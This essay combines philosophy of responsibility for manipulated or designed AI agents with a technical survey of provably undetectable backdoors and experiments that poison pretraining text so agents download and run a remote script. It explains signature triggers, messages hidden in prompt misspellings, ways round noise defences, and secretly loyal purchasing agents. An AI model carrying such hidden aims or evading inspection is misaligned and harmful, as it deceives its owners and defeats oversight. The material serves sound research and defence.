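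Soft-line replies are vulnerable because an opponent can invent a victim who meets whatever further condition they place on responsibility. For example, if we excuse Beth because the brainwashers bypassed her adult judgement, that excuse does not cover Ernie, another of Mele's characters. The goddess Diana creates Ernie as a zygote because she knows he will perform a certain act thirty years later, and he has no judgement yet for her to bypass.

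"Hard-line" replies hold that the manipulated agent can still be responsible. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, by a self-described hard-liner, calls a soft-line reply to Pereboom ill-advised. Michael McKenna's version of the hard line, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, runs Pereboom's series backwards. Someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should keep an open mind about the button case too. Hard-liners also point to new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control. McKenna allows that a manipulated person is responsible for fewer things than other people. Sally might be responsible for the murder but not for being the kind of person who commits one.

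The reversal weakens Pereboom's argument but doesn't establish that Plum is responsible. It leaves us undecided about him, while many people don't feel undecided about Sally.

There is also reason to doubt that determinism is what excuses Plum. If there were a small random chance that he would faint just before deciding, nothing would guarantee the murder, yet he would seem no more to blame than before. The manipulators may not be essential either. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally and whose values change in the same way, but because of a freak electromagnetic storm over her house. If Natalie has an excuse, an AI system whose training went wrong by accident might have the same excuse as one that somebody corrupted on purpose.

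### Whether engineering counts as manipulation

Critics of robot responsibility usually point to a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into future robots. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming a robot with every relevant capacity, including the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that it would still lack autonomy because other people engineered its capacities and character.

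Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on the robot's starting motives. A robot that learns from experience must already have an aim, or it would have no reason to learn. Its designers supply this first aim, perhaps as a reward function, which scores outcomes so that the robot can try to maximise its score. Mele calls an attitude "practically unsheddable" if the agent's own psychology prevents it from deliberately creating the conditions in which it could lose the attitude. If the agent didn't arrange this itself, the attitude is compelled. Mele imagined a devil who creates an agent with such attitudes, and Hakli and Mäkelä put the robot's engineers in the devil's position. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up a peace activist.

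An obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or their parents. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reply that people can be autonomous in a deterministic world if their choices come from their own authentic goals and values, but that engineering prevents a robot's goals from being authentic. A compatibilist can still ask why a craving for sugar is authentic if it came from evolution but inauthentic if it came from an engineer. In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Zacharus Gudmunsen criticises Hakli and Mäkelä for leaving this difference unexplained, and notes that Mele is more lenient about design than they are. Mele thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, even though Diana planned him.

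In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to build. Among the positions his thesis surveys, Frankfurt's requires a robot to have the right internal structure when it acts, regardless of who put it there. John Fischer's requires the robot to act from its own decision-making mechanism. A mechanism built in from the start can qualify, but not if somebody later overrides it.

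*Artificial Moral Agency* defends a stricter test, under which an agent is not autonomous over an act if another agent's action is the act's causal source, meaning the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. Parents are not the causal source of their child's acts, because their decision to have a child doesn't reliably produce any particular behaviour. A machine's designers usually are, because it would have behaved differently if they had wanted a different function. The thesis concludes that no existing artificial system is autonomous, but one that evolved through a suitable process might be.

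Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation, but allows that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible. People also design companies, but he argues that companies are responsible for what they do because their choices, unlike a machine's, depend on human members who can choose freely.

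Gudmunsen's conclusion in the 2025 paper is therefore about what engineers could build, and someone could accept it while still believing that no robot has ever been responsible for anything.

### What a backdoor adds to ordinary design

If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, a backdoor makes no difference to a robot's autonomy, because the robot's aims were already engineered and it had no autonomy to lose. A backdoor matters more if ordinary design can leave an agent autonomous.

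On Frankfurt's view, how far a hidden aim belongs to the agent depends on how well it fits with everything else the agent wants. A password that makes a robot run one command has no connection to its other values, so the resulting act isn't really the robot's own. A broad secret loyalty, which shapes how the robot plans and what it notices, could be as much a part of it as Beth's new love of work is part of her. Oddly, the more thoroughly an installer corrupts the agent, the stronger the case for holding the agent responsible.

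The causal-source test gives a different result. A developer who trains a general-purpose assistant may have little idea what it will do in a particular situation, but an installer who fixes both the trigger and the payload has determined one act in detail. So even if a design is weak enough to leave the agent free in general, the backdoor takes away its freedom over that act. McKenna would call this local manipulation, as opposed to global manipulation, which changes an agent's whole way of deciding. The agent could remain responsible for everything else it does.

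Secrecy doesn't directly affect where an aim came from. If the dean confessed to Beth, her values would still have the same history. But she could then ask for her old values back, though she might not want them.

### Three agents that behave alike

Suppose a hospital tests three AI agents for buying medical supplies, and so far all three have made identical purchases. The open agent follows rules that its developer has published. The loyal agent normally follows these rules too, but an engineer has secretly trained it to favour one supplier on large enough contracts. The steered agent has no hidden aim, but the engineer can send it orders through a hidden login.

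The open agent can read its published rules and compare them with what it does, although it may miss habits that training gave it by accident. It can't rewrite its weights by reflection, but it can tell the hospital that a rule is bad, and the hospital can ask the developer to change the rule. Hakli and Mäkelä would add that the agent still can't shed its most basic aims. The developer answers for the rules and the hospital for its decision to use the agent, but dividing the blame may be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

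The loyal agent may be unable to describe its real aim, because training can give a model a disposition without the ability to report it. It may also know the aim and keep quiet. Its purchasing record gives no evidence of the aim until the large contract arrives. If the agent discovers the loyalty, it might disown it, as the mercenary disowned his father's values. But if the loyalty also shapes the standards by which the agent judges its aims, the agent will probably approve of what it finds, as Beth did.

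The engineer is responsible for what the loyal agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility agree on: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and freedom to choose. The engineer meets all three. He has a poor defence even if he never imagined the fraud the agent invented, because he deliberately gave it a corrupt aim and left the means to its judgement. For the same reason, he gets little help from the "responsibility gap" Andreas Matthias described in 2004, in which people can less reasonably be held responsible for what machines do as the machines become harder to control. The supplier shares the blame if it asked for the loyalty or knew about it. The hospital and the engineer's colleagues have an excuse if they couldn't reasonably have found out.

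The steered agent can examine its aims and correctly find nothing wrong with them, because the problem is the login, which it may be unable to inspect. It might notice a purchase in the records that it never chose if the engineer replaces its tool calls, but it can't distinguish text he sends from a real instruction from the hospital if the two look alike. Revising its aims won't help against orders that bypass them. The engineer is responsible for those orders, just as a drone pilot is responsible for a strike on the other side of the world. But the records will show only that the hospital's agent made the purchase, so suspicion may fall on the hospital first. Anyone else who installed the login and gave him the key shares responsibility for any use they could have foreseen.

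None of this requires us to decide whether the agents are responsible, because blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. Patrick Todd imagined a God who creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. Even if Ernie is to blame, it seems wrong for God to blame him. Todd uses this to argue against compatibilism, while some critics reply that God lacks the standing to blame Ernie because God was involved in the murder. An engineer who says that the loyal agent made its own decision is in a similar position. He may be right about the agent, but he is still responsible for giving it the aim.

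## Mathematical proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

The hospital couldn't tell its three agents apart because it had seen only a few purchases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, neither a longer trial nor an expert reading the loyal agent's weights would expose the difference. Like most of modern cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems would take any computer impossibly long to solve.

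In their example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and either approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen, and it does well. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval after a tiny change to the application, such as different final digits in the loan amount. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to people who expect a refusal, and these customers submit the altered applications to the bank themselves.

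### What "undetectable" means

An honest training procedure, called Train, takes data and returns a classifier *h*, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The attacker uses two algorithms instead:

- **Backdoor** takes the same data and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes any input *x* and the key, and returns an altered input *x′* that is close to *x* but gets the opposite answer, so that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

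"Close" means that the change stays below a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of input entries that may differ. The trigger can therefore be different for every input, unlike a fixed password.

Suppose a tester receives one classifier from either Train or Backdoor and has to say which produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester is almost equally likely to answer "backdoored" in both cases. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number the attacker sets, much like the length of a cryptographic key. "Almost equally" means that as *n* grows, the gap between the two probabilities eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every further power. The tester may know everything about how Backdoor works except the secret key.

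Whether a backdoor can be detected depends heavily on how much the tester can see. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, while one with white-box access also gets the weights. Under either kind of access, an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the tester could efficiently measure the drop.

### A signature as the trigger

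Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simplified backdoor in which each input is a long list of numbers. Snoogle divides the list into, say, 128 groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group at random. The classifier counts how many numbers in each group are zero or above. If all 128 counts are odd or even as assigned, it gives whatever answer Snoogle encoded in one chosen entry of the list. Otherwise it passes the input to the ordinary model. Snoogle can make any input match the assignments by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

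Each group matches by luck half the time, so an input chosen without the secret has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of matching them all. A bank that tried a billion inputs a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of triggering the backdoor.

This version has two weaknesses. Someone who reads the weights can find the secret assignments, and someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work them out. Digital signatures remove the second weakness and reduce the first. In a signature scheme, a private signing key produces signatures and a matching public key verifies them. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The full construction works as follows:

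1. Snoogle creates a pair of keys. It builds the public key into the classifier and keeps the signing key as its backdoor key.
2. The classifier treats every input as a message, one bit for a requested answer, and a space that might contain a signature.
3. If the space contains a valid signature of the message and the bit, the classifier gives the requested answer. Otherwise it uses the ordinary model.
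4. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle sets the bit, signs the result and writes the signature into the space.

The honest and backdoored classifiers give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. A tester would therefore have to forge a signature, producing a valid one without the signing key, to tell them apart by submitting inputs. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

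A customer who has bought ten cleaned profiles still can't produce an eleventh. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It protects Snoogle's business, and it also limits an investigator, who could show that the ten profiles work but couldn't make new ones.

The guarantee covers black-box access only. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, who might well find it but could not trigger the backdoor. The input must also have room for a signature. A photograph can hold one in slight variations of its pixels, but a loan form with a dozen fields may not have enough room.

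### What further training can't remove

A bank that distrusts Snoogle might train the classifier further on its own data, hoping to damage any backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces them. If a tiny change to a weight has no effect on the errors, it leaves that weight alone.

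The signature check never activates on the bank's data, because none of the data contains a valid signature. In most natural versions of the construction, small changes to the check's weights therefore don't affect any answer the bank sees, so training leaves those weights unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result. They take any network, place three copies side by side, and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Since no single weight change affects the output, gradient descent toward any goal leaves the network unchanged. An attacker would probably avoid this method, because an owner who found that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious. The simple signature check is more dangerous because the rest of the model keeps learning normally.

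Neither argument covers an owner who makes large changes to many weights at once or trains a new model from scratch. (Researchers have also tested removal methods on real backdoors, with mixed results.)

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues study white-box access in a simple type of network that uses random Fourier features. The trainer picks the weights of its single hidden layer at random and leaves them fixed. Training sets only the weights that combine the hidden layer's outputs.

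Each hidden unit has its own list of random numbers *g* and a random offset *b*. It multiplies the input by *g* entry by entry, adds up the products (written *g*·*x*), and outputs

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)).

The classifier approves the loan if the weighted sum of these outputs is positive. An honest trainer draws the numbers in *g* from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The attacker first picks a secret list *k*, and then draws each *g* so that *g*·*k* comes out very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle inside that unit's cosine by 2π × 3.5 = 7π. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. This happens in every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign and so does the answer. (The match to a half is only approximate, so the proof also assumes that the sum is never too close to zero.)

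Someone who knew *k* could see the tampering at once, because the attacker's numbers bunch into thin layers along that direction, though they look normal at right angles to it. Finding the layers without *k* is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

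The attacker follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. Even a complete record of the training run, including the random numbers, would look like the record of an honest run.

This result covers far fewer models than the signature construction does. Practical networks usually have many layers, all of them trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their network as a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. A single customer could also copy the backdoor and set up a rival service, because the difference between an application before and after cleaning is exactly *k*.

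The proofs also bear on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Many classifiers that have no backdoor are vulnerable to them. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker who could plant an undetectable backdoor with respect to that method could deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish it from a robust one. Inspecting the finished classifier would therefore not be enough to certify that it is robust.

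### Backdoors that unlimited computing can't detect

All these guarantees would fail against a tester with unlimited computing power, who could try every key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed backdoors without this weakness for a class of deep networks. These backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that the attacker's method produces almost the same probability distribution over models as honest training does. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are. If it is 0.01, a tester who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can guess which it is correctly at most 50.5% of the time, however long the test runs.

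The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a grid of normally distributed random numbers, which compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers may not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs by more than a bounded amount.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

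An honest trainer draws the grid *A* at random. The attacker first chooses a key *z*, a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws a random grid for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, the first layer gives *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*. The later layers can't magnify the small difference much, so the model gives nearly the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*.

Trying every possible key doesn't expose the attacker, because grids without a backdoor have keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, and if a grid compresses its input enough, some of them will almost certainly give a result close to zero by chance. Finding one efficiently is as hard as the lattice problems mentioned above, and the attacker has one only because they chose it before the grid.

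The attacker's method still leaves a slight trace, because it produces grids with many such keys a little more often than the honest method does. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can use this to gain an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*), and that no test can do much better. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (*n*) into a hundred (*m*), the advantage is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The trace shrinks as the compression increases, but too slowly to meet the 2022 definition's strict cryptographic standard.

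The holder of this key can turn any input into a quite different one that the model can hardly distinguish from the original. Unlike Snoogle's key, it doesn't let the holder choose the answer. In a system that compares photographs, the holder could cause a false match or hide a picture that the system should have flagged. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control in the same way.

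They also report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn told them of a weakness in the random-feature backdoor of 2022. An efficient attacker without the key can make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no special power. In the newer construction, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that the model confuses to a comparable degree. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with *n*/*m*.

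Bogdanov and colleagues ran a small test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The second constraint rules out an ordinary classifier, because its last layers compress every picture into ten categories. They therefore trained a backdoored network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier working from those lists was about 89% accurate. The list for a visibly altered boot was much closer to the original boot's list than to that of another boot from the collection. But the network's first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256. At that size √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little concealment. The constraints seem workable, but the test doesn't establish that a network this small can hide its backdoor.

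In a separate test on single-layer networks with 100 input numbers, the planted key reduced the output to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover a key that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it's plausible that no efficient test would find such a key, but they haven't proved this.

A developer can also use this construction legitimately, to show that it trained a model it suspects someone has copied. It would reveal *z*, and a judge would only need to run the model on *z* and on an input of all zeros and check that the outputs are almost the same. Revealing *z* gives the secret away, but the developer could repeat the demonstration with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that someone knows a secret without disclosing it. A developer who can prove authorship this way also holds a working backdoor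 key, whether or not it intends to use it.

### Obfuscated models and image classifiers

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any design, under the strong assumption that honest developers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

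The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The attacker adds a check to the model that runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a stored number. Only a secret seed that generates the stored number will pass the check. If the stored number were truly random instead, almost certainly no seed would generate it. The check would then never pass, the model would behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would hide the check. Since no efficient test can tell a pseudorandom number from a truly random one, none can tell whether the model contains a check that the secret seed can pass or one that nothing can pass.

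Kalavasis and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Text can't be varied imperceptibly, as pixels can, so they assume there is a way to hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking prompt. For example, a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. When the hidden message contains the seed, a second, malicious model takes over. They don't build such a hiding method, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider indistinguishability obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use at present. An attacker who released an obfuscated model would also draw attention to it until developers obfuscate their models routinely.

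Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a classifier that somebody else trained honestly. They strengthen its response along a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs, then add random noise to the weights to hide the change. They prove that finding this direction is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few variables. Most theorists believe that no efficient method can solve sparse PCA in the range the attack uses.

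Choudhary and colleagues prove that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a copy of the original with only the noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no normal training process produces such a noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection by showing that the noise changes none of the original classifier's answers if the classifier is confident enough in them. The noisy copy is then harmless, and a detector would be wrong to reject it.

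This is a sound argument against a detector that must never reject a harmless model. But a cautious buyer can accept some mistakes, and might refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. If the original is public, the buyer can also compare the two files. In the experiments, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, a drop that someone who knew the original's score might notice. The backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

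Eggen and colleagues avoid the noisy copy but don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. Any network that can distinguish cats from dogs must have an internal direction that separates the two. They find this direction in a trained network and strengthen it, then design a trigger that pushes an image along it. They conjecture that nobody can reliably tell a direction strengthened this way from one that training made strong, because nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that normal training produces. Their attack succeeded on two common types of network and resisted the defences they tried, though a better defence could still work.

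### What the proofs leave open for language-model agents

| Result | Models covered | Access allowed to the tester | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and answers | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights | Proved, if lattice problems are hard |
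| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest developers obfuscate too | All weights | Proved, if secure obfuscation exists; the language-model version also assumes a way to hide messages in text |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Proved, if sparse PCA is hard and the classifier is confident enough; also tested |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Conjectured and tested |
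| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks under three constraints | All weights and unlimited computing | Concealment proved outright, apart from a slight trace; the key holder's advantage assumes hard lattice problems |

None of these results proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. The newest theorem doesn't apply to such a model because a language model learns its first layer during training.

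The signature argument carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on the answer being yes or no. It would also apply to an agent that behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A signature can fit into about ninety characters of text, and code repositories are full of random-looking strings of that length. If the owner can reach the agent only through a provider's servers, no practical number of test prompts would reveal the backdoor. However, the attacker would still have to make the model verify signatures. According to Eggen and colleagues, earlier researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These backdoors were infeasible to trigger without the key, but they fell short of full white-box undetectability. An attacker could instead put the check in the software around the model,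 where a programmer could find it by reading the code.

The proofs also give much less protection to an attacker who can only poison data. In all of these constructions the attacker controls the training run or the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably fail their white-box definition, because statistical methods can pick up the traces it leaves. A backdoor that someone plants by editing web pages therefore can't borrow its secrecy from these theorems. (How well practical detectors find such backdoors is a matter for experiment.)

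The theorems also do not cover every kind of trigger. Random testing fails when the trigger is a cryptographic signature, because nobody produces a valid one by accident. The coding agent that inserts bugs into software for American federal contractors is triggered by something that occurs in ordinary work, so a tester who tried enough realistic American code would set it off. The tester would still have to recognise the bug, but cryptography would not prevent them from finding it. The same is true of a secret loyalty that has no password. These proofs give less assurance that a backdoor will stay hidden when its installer leaves more to the model's own judgement.

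The definition of undetectability assumes a tester who has never seen the backdoor in use. Once the key holder sends a trigger, the agent's logs may contain the signed input and the strange action that followed. The owner can then resubmit the input to reproduce the action. An undetectable backdoor might therefore be safest for its installer if used only once, for something the owner can't undo.

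### Verified training

If testing the finished model can't show whether it has a backdoor, the bank could check how Snoogle made it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest protocols in which a trainer proves that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly. Snoogle would have to supply this proof with the classifier, and the bank could check it without repeating the training. A classifier with an added signature check would fail verification, because the agreed algorithm would not have produced it.

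The random-feature backdoor would pass, since Snoogle did run the algorithm and cheated only on the random numbers. The bank therefore has to secure the random numbers too. It could supply them itself, require a proof that Snoogle drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly with a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. The same precaution should stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which also departs from honest training only in its random numbers.

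In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that proving a model was trained correctly takes considerably more work than training it, though they hoped the technology would improve. They regard another limit as more serious. The method suits a bank that knows exactly how to train its classifier and only wants to rent computers. If the bank also pays for expertise, Snoogle chooses the algorithm and perhaps the data, so it could give a flawless proof that it had trained correctly on poisoned data. Most buyers of language-model agents are in this position, because the developer makes all of these choices.

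### Adding noise to inputs

The bank could also leave any backdoor in place and try to disable its trigger. It would make several copies of each application, add a little random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers. A trigger that depends on exact final digits would probably stop working.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this for models that give a score between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores of two inputs differ by at most about 3.84/σ times the distance between the inputs. With σ = 40, a trigger that moves an input by a distance of 1 changes the averaged score by less than 0.1. The bound holds however maliciously someone designed the model, so the bank doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor.

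The noise also blurs real differences between applicants, so more of it makes the model less accurate. The bank has to guess how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who learns the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their signature would survive some noise if it used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a partly damaged message.

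Adding noise to text is harder. Changing a few characters in a file path or a line of code can ruin an agent's task before it affects any backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having a second language model correct the typos in each prompt, which would erase a message hidden in the misspellings. They concede that an attacker could modify the backdoor to get around this. One way would presumably be to hide the message in the choice between two correctly spelt synonyms.

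## Experiments that plant backdoors in AI agents

The proofs about undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who controls the training run or the finished weights. Researchers have also tested attackers with much less access, including one who can only publish text on the internet. Their experiments measure how often a planted backdoor works and how much tampering it takes, which the proofs do not cover.

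### Poisoning public text

The fullest test of what an outside attacker could do is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which fellows and staff of the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The imagined attacker can slip documents into the web text a developer uses for pretraining, but doesn't know the model's design, how the developer will train it afterwards, or what instructions and tools the finished agent will have.

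Acting as the attacker, the researchers had a language model write short documents on many computing topics and in many styles, all of which linked a trigger to a payload. These documents made up 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens. Acting as the developer, they trained three models on that set from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They then put each model through the usual further stages of training, all on clean data, to make it a command-line agent, which answers a request with a command for the computer to run. They ran the whole process three times for each model, with different random seeds.

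The payload was a command to download a script from a fixed web address and run it. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a sequence of symbols that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the key holder has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The everyday trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which people at that company would type during their work.

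With the everyday trigger, the largest agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. With the rare trigger, it did so on 10.5%. Success rose steadily with the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | Everyday trigger, 32 tries | Everyday trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
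| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

All three models were trained on the same poisoned text, so dilution can't explain the trend. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. Each figure in the table is an average of only three runs, and the runs differed a lot. With the everyday trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

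Without a trigger, the finished agents almost never produced the payload. They never did so on a standard set of 300 requests for shell commands, and did so in at most 0.06% of replies to the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed. Agents trained in the same way without poison never produced it at all. Poisoning didn't noticeably hurt the models' general performance either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

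The style of the documents mattered a great deal. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the payload, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the everyday trigger and the largest model, the conversations achieved 3.2% and the prose 92.7%. This is a problem for developers who filter training data, because fake agent transcripts are much easier to spot than another technical note.

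The everyday and rare triggers were tested with different prompts, so the results don't show that everyday triggers are nine times as effective. The rare trigger appeared in a snippet of text attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files last changed. The everyday trigger appeared in requests to set something up, one of which asked the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a far more natural response to a setup request. The researchers also showed that the trigger works on paths the model had never seen, but they report no control using the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The backdoor may therefore be less selective than the near-zero rate of false triggers suggests.

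### One try and thirty-two tries

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the payload appeared in any of the replies. This produces a higher score than running each prompt once, because the payload has 32 chances to appear.

The backdoor also works much better on some prompts than on others. If the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance of working in every try on every prompt, 32 tries would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts where the payload is fairly likely, while on most prompts it hardly ever appears. A key holder who learned which prompts these are could succeed much more often than average.

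Which figure matters depends on the key holder's goal. A key holder targeting one company, whose staff send the agent similar requests every day, gets many tries and needs only one to work. If the key holder instead puts the rare trigger on a popular web page, they get one try at each of many agents. At a 1.8% success rate, 10,000 visiting agents would yield about 180 successes if their tasks resembled the test prompts. A key holder with only one try at one machine would probably fail.

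The researchers searched the agent's replies for the payload but did not run any of these commands. They asked another language model to judge a sample of the payloads they found. It judged that 98.5% of the everyday-trigger payloads and 93.7% of the rare-trigger ones would have downloaded and run the script.

### From a fixed command to remote control

The poisoned documents train the model to run one command, which nobody can change after training. But the command fetches its script from an address that the key holder controls, and the key holder can rewrite the script at any time. The same agent could download a harmless file in March and a program that copies customer records in April, with no change to its weights. An owner who found the backdoor in March would learn the script's address but not what the script would do later.

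The script runs with the agent's permissions, so it could install a program that keeps the computer connected to the key holder. The key holder would then still have access even if the model were replaced.

The key holder's control is still incomplete. With the rare trigger, the key holder chooses roughly when to act by placing the trigger where the agent will encounter it. With the everyday trigger, the victim's own request starts the download, so the key holder decides what happens but not when. Both versions depend on a single web address. The agent's owner can block that address, and anyone else who takes it over also takes over the channel. The researchers recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the agent must issue the command however innocent the trigger looks.

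### Whether the number or the share of documents matters

How hard the attack would be for an outsider depends on how the amount of poison required grows with the size of the training set. The main experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, averaging about 200 tokens each. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, an outsider would need about 50 million such documents if the attack requires a fixed 0.1% share of the data, but still only 500,000 if it requires a fixed number.

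Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found strong evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, at least for a simple payload (writing gibberish after the trigger). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

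Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. They found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they planted a backdoor partway through pretraining that makes a model switch from English to German, using poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. In the second, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

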